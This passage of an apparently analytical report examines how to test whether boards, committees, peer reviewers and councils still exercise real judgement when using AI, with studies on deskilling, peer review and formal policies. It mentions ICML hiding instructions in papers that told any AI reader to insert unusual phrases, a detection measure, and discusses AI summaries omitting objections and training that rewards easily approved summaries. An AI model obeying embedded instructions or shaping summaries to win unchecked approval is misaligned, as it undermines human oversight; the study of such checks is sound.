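Fear can also produce agreement. In a story Niu takes from the historian Sima Qian, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some stayed silent, and some said it was a deer. The chancellor later had the last group prosecuted. Members may have similar reasons to agree in public when a powerful person or organisation wants a particular decision. To check for this, an assessor can compare an open vote with a secret one on the same proposal.

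Minutes can also miss a board's most important actions. During the year, four of the companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive. At least two of these departures could have looked voluntary to outsiders, but directors revealed in interviews that the board had forced them. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also had no record of conversations outside the boardroom, and they studied only 11 companies, all partly or wholly state-owned.

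The study is still a useful warning against blaming AI for a practice that predates it. If a board has always received a single option, receiving a single AI-written option doesn't mean it has lost a choice. The managers who used to prepare the proposal may have lost one instead. An assessor should therefore compare the body's current practice with its records from before it adopted AI.

### Amendments and delays in authoritarian legislatures

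Political scientists have studied a similar problem in parliaments that seem to exist only to approve what the government wants. A simple test is whether bills change while parliament considers them. Noble (2018), in *New research shows even authoritarian regimes struggle to pass laws*, examined budget data from 33 countries without free and fair elections. Around three quarters of those that supplied data reported that spending figures had changed while the budget was in parliament.

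Noble then compared the original and final texts of 837 Russian laws that the government or president had proposed between 2008 and 2013. Most had changed, some dramatically. One bill began as two pages about registering aircraft and four months later had grown to 65 pages, many of them about tax. An assessor who only counted amendments would have concluded that the Russian parliament was powerful.

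The amendments, however, came mainly from disagreements within the executive. Some ministers were still negotiating when a bill went to parliament. Others learned of a colleague's plan only at that point and used the parliamentary stage to change it. Legislators could remain loyal throughout and approve whatever the ministers settled on. *Authoritarian Amendments* (2020), the journal version of Noble's research, argues that a divided executive can use a legislature to share information and monitor its own members. A body can therefore be useful to the people in power without controlling them.

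Delay is equally ambiguous, because a law may be slow to pass when leaders disagree, even if no legislator resisted it. In China, 48 percent of laws miss the period set for them in legislative plans, and about 12 percent take more than ten years to pass, according to research by Rory Truex in NPC Observer's *Scholarship Highlight Haste and Delay in the Chinese Legislative System* (2018). Truex attributes the differences in timing to divisions within the ruling coalition and sudden public attention to an issue.

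Checking whether people still make the decisions in a body that uses AI means tracing each amendment to its author. An ethics board might change 40 percent of the studies it receives because its software suggests new wording for consent forms. A company's AI committee might send back many proposals because the legal and sales departments are using it to argue with each other. Both bodies would have a long record of amendments, though their members might have written none of them.

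### Scoring legal powers and practice separately

Counting votes and amendments can't show what a legislature would do in a crisis that hasn't happened. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, surveys people who know each country well. It distinguishes what is true "by law" from what is true "in practice". For example, V-Dem asks whether the law requires the legislature's approval to declare war, and whether the legislature routinely questions government officials in practice. It also asks whether legislators control the money for their own work or depend on the executive's favour.

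Experts rate how likely the legislature would be to investigate and reach an unfavourable conclusion if the executive did something illegal or unethical, on a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "certain or nearly certain". This question is especially useful for judging other bodies. A legislature can score high even if its government has behaved well, or low despite having held many harmless inquiries.

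*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) explains how the V-Dem project combines ratings from over 5,000 experts into an index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. A country can score well on two of the five components, elected officials and voting rights, by meeting formal criteria. The other three are clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average, in which each formal component counts half as much as each of the others. The other half is all five components multiplied together, so one very low score pulls the result down.

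Take an invented country that scores 1 on both formal components but only 0.2 on the other three. A simple average would give it 0.52. V-Dem's weighted average is

⅛ × 1 + ⅛ × 1 + ¼ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.40,

and the product is 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The index is the mean of these, or about 0.20. For most countries the choice of formula matters little, because the components tend to rise and fall together. It matters most where good laws hide bad practice.

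An assessor can borrow the method for an ethics board by asking former members, applicants and nurses who work on its studies to rate it separately. One question could be how likely the board would be to refuse a dangerous study from the hospital's most important department if the AI's summary recommended approval. Raters should support each answer with something they saw, so that the board doesn't score well just because its minutes are tidy. Strong disagreement among raters is a reason to investigate further rather than average the scores.

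### AI in peer review

AI use is better measured in scientific peer review than in other kinds of group decision. Several researchers review a paper, and at large conferences an area chair combines their views into a recommendation. In one survey of over 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, more than half said they had used AI when reviewing.

Estimates of how many reviews AI writes depend heavily on the detection method. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detection programs on reviews of about 600 papers from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. One program classified 24 percent of the reviews as written by AI and 32 percent as refined by it. The other classified 5 percent as written by AI and 61 percent as refined by it. Both detected AI in more than half of the reviews, but their results differed on how often it had written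 the review rather than refined it. Neither program can identify whose judgement a review contains, because a reviewer can rewrite an AI's opinion by hand.

Another machine learning conference, ICML, ran an experiment in 2026 with more than 24,000 papers, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The experiment compared a complete ban on AI language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the conference randomly assigned 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy.

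| Result | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Reviews a detector classified as human-written | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The policy had almost no effect on the decisions, but the experiment can't establish that AI does not influence peer review. The ban changed how the detector classified only about 22 reviews in 100, because many reviewers broke it and many others would not have used AI anyway. Any effect of using AI would therefore be about 4.5 times (1 / 0.22) as large as the effect of the policy. Allowing for chance, a rough calculation puts the effect of using AI between 12 percentage points fewer acceptances and 8 points more.

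AI could also have changed which papers the conference accepted without changing the averages. If it led reviewers to accept 500 papers they would have rejected and reject 500 they would have accepted, the acceptance rate would stay the same. The experiment randomised permission to use AI, not what the AI recommended, so it did not measure the influence of the AI's advice.

It did show that many reviewers were not following the rules on AI. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of respondents under the ban said they had used AI. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent admitted a prohibited use, such as asking the AI for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The conference had also hidden instructions in the papers covered by the ban, telling any AI that read one to include two unusual phrases in its answer. This caught only about 1.5 percent of reviews. The survey was voluntary,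 but it is hard to see why many respondents would falsely confess. An assessor should check whether people actually follow a policy that forbids AI.

Some area chairs also used AI later, when turning the reviews into a single recommendation. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had used AI, about 33 of them to combine the reviewers' opinions. The conference had given them no specific guidance. If the AI's summary left out one reviewer's serious objection, the paper might get a bad decision despite several independent human reviews, and a trace that stopped at the reviews would miss the omission.

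Human review is unreliable, which is a good argument for using AI here anyway. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews noticed a flaw that researchers had inserted, while an older model, GPT-4, could find certain flaws. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment at another conference, which found that a paper's outcome depended a lot on who reviewed it. At ICLR in 2025, 27 percent of reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews, and blinded evaluators found the results more informative. The reviewers still wrote the reviews, so the AI may have added information without taking over the decision.

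The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence went further for its 2026 conference by providing complete AI reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions, but that the AI misread some equations and tables and had trouble judging which problems were important. The last weakness matters for any board, because boards often exist mainly to decide what is important. A clearly labelled AI review can help members find problems while leaving them to decide how serious each one is.

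Longer or more polished reviews are weak evidence that members are thinking harder. Area chairs at ICML gave slightly higher quality ratings to reviews of papers under the permissive policy, but adjusting for length removed about half of the difference. In a second comparison, between randomly assigned reviewers of the same papers, quality ratings did not differ.

### Public comments and citizens' assemblies

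Parliaments, ministries and citizens' assemblies often have to condense thousands of comments into a few pages. How often they use AI for this is much less well documented than in peer review, but researchers have tested how well AI does it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which discusses how AI could expand public deliberation, describes a city council that uses AI to process comments on a building project. The paper warns that the AI may misread or overlook informal comments, because developers typically train summarising systems on formal writing such as news articles and government reports. Well-educated residents could then have more influence on the summary than others who put in the same effort.

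*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which 18 AI models summarised the opinions of 300 Americans on each of ten public questions. The summaries consistently underrepresented minority views and were affected by the order in which a model received the comments. Newer models may do better, but members are unlikely to notice when a summary omits a view.

Asking another AI to check an AI-written summary may not help much. When researchers had general-purpose AI models rate summaries, the models' ratings correlated only weakly with human ones, never above 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A model they trained specifically for the task reached about 0.48.

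Members can do a simple check themselves by reading a random sample of the original comments. If 4 percent of people raised a concern, the chance that it appears at least once in 75 comments is

1 − 0.96^75 ≈ 0.95.

Reading a sample of 75 comments at one minute each takes an hour and a quarter. If the sample contains a serious concern that the summary left out, the council can ask for all similar comments. The check will miss very rare concerns, such as a single engineer's warning that a bridge is unsafe, so people also need a way to reach members directly.

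The main argument for AI in public deliberation is scale. A council that receives 10,000 comments will not read them all, so the alternative to an imperfect AI summary may be a hurried human one. AI can also mediate. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each person would approve of a statement, and used it to produce statements with broad support. This method could help a citizens' assembly find common ground its members had missed.

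AI mediation could also end an argument too early. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports this use of AI but warns that systems may collapse different views into a false consensus. It proposes, among other things, judging these systems by the quality of the discussion rather than by users' satisfaction. People may be pleased with a vague statement that avoids the question they disagree about. An assessor can check for this by asking participants to describe, in their own words, what they still disagree on. If the losing side can't find its position in the final report, the mediation has hidden the disagreement without resolving it.

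### Indicators and the evidence for them

The same few signs are useful across boards, councils and assemblies. Each needs a document that someone can check.

| Indicator | Evidence to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A question sent a paper back | The question, both versions of the paper and the date of the new vote | The AI may have suggested the question |
| Members added an option | The first and final lists of options, with the author of each change | Nobody may have seriously considered the new option |
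| An amendment changed the substance | Both texts, and what somebody had to do differently as a result | The sponsor or the AI may have written it |
| Members used sources outside the AI's summary | Access logs, notes of telephone calls or site visits | Opening a document does not prove that anyone read it |
| Members dissented and gave reasons | Written objections and the replies to them | One member may object to everything |
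| The body refused something the sponsor wanted | The request, the refusal and what the sponsor did next | The AI may have recommended the refusal, or the sponsor may have gone ahead anyway |

The last refusal deserves the most attention because it usually costs the members something. It is especially informative if the AI had recommended approval.

The absence of a sign is stronger evidence in a body that decides often. Suppose members of a healthy board take the initiative on 8 percent of items, as the Israeli boards did. The chance of seeing no initiative in the ethics board's 60 decisions is then 0.92^60, or less than 1 percent, compared with 37 percent in the council's 12. A year without initiative is therefore a strong reason to investigate the ethics board, but it could easily happen by chance at the council. The 8 percent is only a rough guide, because it comes from company boards,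 whose work is different.

### An ethics-board decision from agenda to vote

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's heart department asks the nine-member ethics board to approve a study of whether patients over 70 can safely stop taking a blood thinner after three months instead of six. The board approves it unanimously, on condition that the department make the consent form clearer. An assessor picks this decision at random and traces it back to the agenda. The trace follows in chronological order.

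| Stage | What happened | Who did the work | Did anyone check the originals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The study got a 15-minute slot for low-risk proposals | AI sorted the proposals, and a secretary accepted the result | No |
| Evidence search | The search found 31 earlier studies, and the summary covered eight | AI | No |
| List of options | Approve, or approve with a clearer consent form | AI | No |
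| Briefing paper | Six pages summarised a 140-page study plan | AI wrote it, and the secretary corrected two names | No |
| Debate | Three members asked questions | People | One member had opened the study plan |
| Vote | Nine to none in favour, with the condition | People | No |

The version history shows that the condition was already in the AI's first draft, although it looks like an amendment by the board. The member who had opened the study plan, a statistician, did review one part of the study, checking whether it had enough patients and concluding that it did.

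A nurse on the board asked who would watch the patients at weekends. The chair quoted the briefing paper's phrase "regular monitoring", and the discussion moved on without anyone opening the study plan to check. The plan provided for monitoring on weekdays only, so the nurse had found a real problem without having read it.

The assessor then asked a librarian to repeat the evidence search. One of the 23 studies missing from the summary reported more strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat who had stopped the drug early. Six experienced members of other ethics boards agreed to decide the case. Three received the original briefing paper, and all approved the study. The other three received a version that included the stroke finding and the weekday schedule, and two of them refused to approve the study unless the department excluded patients with an irregular heartbeat and added weekend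 monitoring. With only six people, the difference could be due to chance, but it shows that the omissions might have affected the decision.

The assessor traced nine more decisions. In one, the vote was also nine to none, and the members asked no questions during the meeting. But two weeks earlier, a pharmacist on the board had read the full study plan and telephoned the researcher about a dangerous dose. In response, the researcher halved the dose and sent in a new plan, which the AI summarised for the meeting.

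## Testing whether people could still do the work without the AI

The pharmacist who noticed the dangerous dose probably learned to check doses before the hospital had AI. If the pharmacist retires and the successor has only ever worked from AI summaries, the ethics board keeps the same powers and procedures but may miss the next dangerous dose. A body can therefore pass every check described so far and still be in a capability trap, because those checks measure how well its present members review, not whether anyone is acquiring the skills to replace them. The sign to watch is how well its people do the work without the AI, measured the same way every year.

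### Less practice for harder moments

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this risk in factories and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. Automation usually leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An operator who once ran a plant by hand loses practice after years of watching, but handling a failure takes more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute.

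Even a highly motivated person also can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also asks the operator to judge the decisions of a machine that was installed because it decides better than the operator does.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants, monitored by people who had once run them manually, were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

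The paper argues from examples rather than measurements. A loan officer also has hours to think, while a plant operator may have seconds. But its point about later generations applies to any office where people leave.

### How experience disappears while the headcount stays the same

Suppose a bank has 200 loan officers who all learned the job before the AI arrived. Each year, 15 percent of those who remain leave, and the bank replaces them with newcomers who only ever work with the AI. After five years, the share of the original experience that remains is

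0.85^5 ≈ 0.44.

The table also assumes that, without the AI, the original officers decide 85 percent of cases correctly and newcomers 60 percent, and that large loans need three signatures from officers picked at random.

| Years since the AI arrived | Original officers left | Average unaided accuracy | Large loans with at least one original officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 85% | 100% |
| 1 | 170 | 81% | Nearly 100% |
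| 3 | 123 | 75% | 94% |
| 5 | 89 | 71% | 83% |
| 10 | 39 | 65% | 48% |

The bank's accuracy without the AI falls by 14 percentage points in five years, even though it has 200 officers throughout and none of them has forgotten anything. The real decline would be slower if newcomers learned from their older colleagues, and faster if those colleagues also lost practice or if the best of them left first.

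### Running the test

To measure this, the bank can regularly have its officers decide a sample of recent cases without the AI. Each officer gets the original documents, with no AI summary or recommendation, and as much time as a proper review takes. The bank handles the real application as usual, so a mistake in the test harms nobody.

The bank then needs a reference to score the officers' answers against. Repayment records are useful for loans it approved, but they arrive late and don't exist for loans it refused. For the rest, outside experts can decide the cases blind, as they do when the bank estimates the AI's error rate. The bank can't use the AI's answers as the reference, because officers would then score well by making the same mistakes.

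Cases can also become easier or harder over time, so the bank should keep about 30 of them secret and reuse them every year with different officers. If scores fall on these cases too, harder applications aren't the cause.

Two hundred decisions a year take 100 hours at half an hour each. If officers get about 80 percent right, the 95 percent margin of error for the change between two years is

2 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.08,

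or eight percentage points. With 50 decisions a year it is 16 points, which could hide a serious decline. A small board can pool several years or have each member judge a set of old cases alone.

Testers should keep the results separate by year and by length of service. In the example above, separate results would show that the original officers are as good as ever and that newcomers never learned the work. From the overall average, the bank might conclude that officers are forgetting their job and pay for refresher courses. Following the same people from year to year also helps, since an average can fall because good officers have left.

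If the bank never tested its officers before it adopted AI, it can give today's officers files from that time to decide again. The outside experts then score the new and original decisions without knowing which are which.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible growths. The AI was active only on some dates, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

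In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they performed without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

In early 2022, the detection rate was 25.3 percent with the AI switched on, about three points higher than without it. Both rates were below the level from before the AI, although for aided examinations the difference could be due to chance. Someone who compared only the two 2022 rates would have concluded that the AI improved detection and missed the drop in unaided detection. A test of unaided skill therefore needs a baseline from before the AI, or at least from as early as possible.

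The study doesn't establish that the AI caused the fall. The centres performed about 74 percent more examinations in the later period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors took. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

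A later Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

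The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The AI also didn't raise the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, which would have given them little reason to lose skill. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent. The Polish conditions are more relevant to a review board, because its members will still be relying on the AI when it makes its next serious error.

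Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a single Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group without AI as in the group with it, and suggests that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths. This is one reading of an observational study, but it is a good reason to score serious misses separately in any test.

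### Learning the work with AI

The doctors in these studies already had their skills, but newcomers may never acquire them. The evidence for this is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews these experiments and distinguishes using existing expertise from developing new expertise.

In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who delegated the work to the AI tended to learn less than those who stayed engaged with it, but the engineers chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the two groups may explain the gap in learning.

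*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with AI and 26 who worked without it. On one task, the AI group took an average of 5.9 minutes, while the others took 11.4. Right after the session, 48 percent of the AI group could accurately recall a line from the code they had submitted, compared with 85 percent of the others. At a later test, 41 percent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. People who can't remember their own code will probably struggle to explain it to a colleague, though recalling code is a different skill from writing it.

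The effect also appears outside programming. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. According to Fan, the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

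Other trials found gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI did better on a test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the gain may not have come from learning. A bank that forbids AI in its own test should therefore supervise the officers who take it.

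Whether people learn while using AI seems to depend on how it helps them. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with GPT-4 and about 1,000 high-school students. Students who could get answers from it did 48 percent better in practice and 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints improved practice results even more and caused no detectable loss in the exam. A newcomer who uses AI may therefore still learn the job if they work out the answers themselves.

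Good work with AI doesn't show which kind of learning has taken place. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they later did without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, warns that two programmers with very different skills can produce the same AI-assisted work, and suggests that contests that prohibit AI can help to tell them apart. Most of the learning trials lasted a few hours or weeks, so they can't show how good a loan officer would be after five years with an AI. Fan therefore doesn't claim that AI is eroding skills across whole populations, only that records of AI use can't show whether it is.

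### What airlines require of pilots

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The sample was small, but the result is a warning for review boards, whose work is almost entirely mental.

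The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilots* section on unusual flight conditions requires airline pilots to satisfactorily complete a set of simulator exercises every 24 months. These include flying a departure and an arrival by hand and recovering from a stall. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, also tells airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights when conditions permit. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

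The FAA's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected situations, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual automatic aids. A bank could similarly test its officers on a kind of business they have rarely seen. The aviation rules show that an industry can make unaided practice compulsory, but they don't show how much practice is enough.

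### Whether overseeing wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. It sums up the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who approve an agent's work stop practising the task, lose track of what the agent is doing and fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation.

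Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak review could make the AI worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries without checking them, and the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will reward confident summaries. The next version is then even easier to approve without reading. They present this as a possibility and offer no new data. Their slogan is too strong as a general law, since the Norwegian doctors kept their detection rate. Their proposals fit the evidence better. They want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, and to rotate between aided and unaided work.

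They expect critics to reply that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before the agents change again. Yearly tests would show whether people at a particular institution are adapting.

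The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) makes a similar case for regulators and companies. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may gradually become less able to sense what a contract has left out. The article recommends asking whether the person in the loop could still do the job without the AI, and says that in many cases they could not. It offers no measurements to support that claim, which is a reason to test people rather than assume they would fail.

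The article also points out that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. This can happen without any conspiracy, because most of the experts work there. An assessor can have the same problem finding people to score an unaided test. If only the AI's supplier can say which answers are right, the supplier also decides how good the reviewers appear to be. Retired staff and experts from institutions that don't use the system are safer choices while they are still available.

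### When the tool is better than the person

One objection to these tests is that nobody needs unaided skill once the tool is better. Accountants no longer practise long division, and their work hasn't suffered. If an AI system gets 99 percent of loan decisions right and officers get 85 percent right without it, the bank would be foolish to let the officers decide alone.

The officers' job is to catch the 1 percent of cases that the AI gets wrong. In 1,000 cases with two possible answers each, the AI makes ten mistakes. Suppose the officers' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Officers who are right 85 percent of the time would disagree with the AI in about 157 cases, including eight or nine of its ten mistakes. Officers who are right 60 percent of the time would disagree in about 402 cases, including only six of the mistakes. People who are much less accurate than the AI can therefore still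 help find its errors, and more skilled people find more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

This benefit shrinks if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, and somebody still has to re-examine the 157 cases. At some point the effort may outweigh the benefit, particularly if another check, such as a separate fraud database, finds the same errors. The bank could then reasonably stop maintaining the skill, as accountants did with long division. But it should also stop calling the officer's signature a safeguard and have a plan for days when the AI isn't available.

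### Doing the task and judging the result

A high score in the unaided test shows that people can do the task, but judging somebody else's answer is a different skill. A restaurant critic can recognise a bad sauce without being able to make a good one. If reviewers can also judge well without being able to do the work, a low score would understate how well they can review the AI's work.

The test can also give too favorable a result, because people who can do the work alone don't always judge well when they see the AI's advice. The physicians in the heart-sound trial, for example, gave up some correct answers after seeing it. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, mentions a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Requarth also distinguishes spotting a wrong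 suggestion from noticing that the AI has changed which questions seem important. An expert may reject every suggestion and still overlook that change.

Much less is known about whether people keep their judgement after they stop doing the task, or develop it if they never did the task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers need solid knowledge of the field to step in when automation fails, and Bainbridge's argument about learning from feedback suggests the same, but neither is a direct test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that studies of how people do it in real settings have only begun. The answer probably depends on the error. Someone who has never assessed a loan can check a figure in a summary against the original, but noticing that an important risk is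 missing requires knowing which risks to expect.

A bank can test whether judgement survives without practice at the task by giving the same staff an unaided test and a set of planted errors. If newcomers do badly without the AI but catch as many errors as the original officers, including omissions, then judgement has survived the lack of practice, at least for those errors. If they catch far fewer, the bank can expect its catch rate to fall as the original officers leave. Newcomers may also catch fewer because they are new, so the fairest comparison is with officers who had the same length of service before the AI arrived, if the bank kept their results.

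## Combining the indicators into a verdict that cannot easily be staged

An assessor who runs several of these checks on a bank's credit committee will probably get mixed results. The loan officers might catch most planted errors even though nobody can find a loan they refused, or they might override the AI every day but fail the test of their skill without it. The assessor should weigh each result by how much more common it is in ceremonial committees than in genuine ones, and by whether the committee could have staged it.

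### From charters to tests

The table starts with evidence that a committee can produce without exercising any control and ends with tests whose outcome the committee doesn't control. The hours are for a bank, with the sample sizes from the earlier examples.

| Kind | Indicator | What it measures | Cost | How it misleads | How easily faked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Charter and oversight policy | The powers reviewers should have | An hour of reading | Targets or software may make the powers unusable | Very easily |
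| Paper | Training certificates | Who attended a course | Minutes | People can attend without learning | Very easily |
| Paper | Interviews and written reasons | How reviewers explain their decisions | A few days | Honest people repeat the AI's arguments as their own | Easily, since AI can draft the reasons |
| Record | Override rate | How often reviewers change a recommendation | Minutes, if software logs it | It is low when the AI is accurate and high when reviewers object at random | Easily, with a quota |
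| Record | Review times and files opened | The most attention a case can have received | About a day | Batches and idle screens distort the times | Easily, by leaving files open |
| Record | A reversal with a known cause | Whether reviewers have changed an outcome for a good reason | A few days | Effective objections may be informal | With effort, by staging a whole case |
| Record | One decision traced from vote to agenda | Who shaped the decision | Several days | One decision may be untypical | With difficulty, if the assessor picks it at random |
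| Test | Blind re-decision of past cases | The AI's error rate, which limits how many errors reviewers can have caught | 200 hours of expert time | Experts disagree about borderline cases | With difficulty, because outsiders decide |
| Test | Unaided work | Whether people could do the job without the AI | 100 hours a year | Doing a task and judging a result are different skills | With difficulty, under supervision |
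| Test | Varied AI advice | Who settles choices between defensible options | 100 hours | A reviewer with a fixed habit looks independent | With difficulty, unless reviewers recognise the test |
| Test | Planted errors | The catch rate | Days of preparation, little of the reviewers' time | Easy faults make weak review look good | With difficulty, unless somebody leaks the list |

Documents can count heavily against a committee. If the charter gives reviewers no power to refuse a loan, an assessor needs little other evidence. But a good charter is almost no evidence in the committee's favour, because ceremonial committees have good charters too. Johnson, in *The Responsible AI Cage*, argues that companies' AI principles and advisory boards often serve to signal that the companies take AI seriously, whether or not anyone makes decisions differently, though Johnson calls this an anecdotal impression.

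Records have to be compared with something. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, pairs each condition for effective review with an indicator that should make failure visible. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing, whatever the official process is. This rule is good for large caseloads but too strict for small ones. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an officer has reviewed 500, there is a 61 percent chance that none of those cases contained an error.

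### Judges who accepted policies as proof

Courts have often given formal policies and procedures too much weight as evidence. US law has long banned discrimination at work without requiring employers to adopt any particular procedure to prevent it. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and formal appraisals. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly took the mere presence of such structures as a sign that an employer had not discriminated. Judges did this most when the employee had little power or when the case depended on something a court can't observe, such as the employer's motives. It is just as hard to observe whether a loan officer really considered an application.

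In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The employer's policy required her to complain to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem with this complaint procedure but still ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to measure how much this mattered. Each structure that a judge relied on without examining it was associated with a fall of about 67 percent in the employee's odds of winning at least part of the case, compared with about 70 percent for each structure that a judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined policy therefore helped an employer almost as much as one the judge had examined and approved. Judges relied on nearly twice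 as many unexamined structures as they examined and approved, and by the end of the 1990s about a third of opinions included at least one unexamined structure.

The study can't show that the policies swayed the judges, who may have decided first and cited the policies afterwards. But the pattern held when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge, so it doesn't just reflect some judges' sympathy for employers. The opinions are decades old and concern employment, and courts don't always defer to a company's procedures. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, for example, did not take Uber's protocols at face value.

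Examining a policy can be simple. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, a company said it refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had not applied the rule to many men whose wives worked there, and that her promotion would not have broken it.

Some formal structures work, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of a later book by Edelman, discusses when symbolic ones might. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that hiring and promotion goals increased the number of women and minority managers when employers were accountable for meeting them, while diversity training did little. Similarly, an oversight charter is more credible if it commits the bank to a catch rate that someone outside the committee measures.

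### An illustrative calculation

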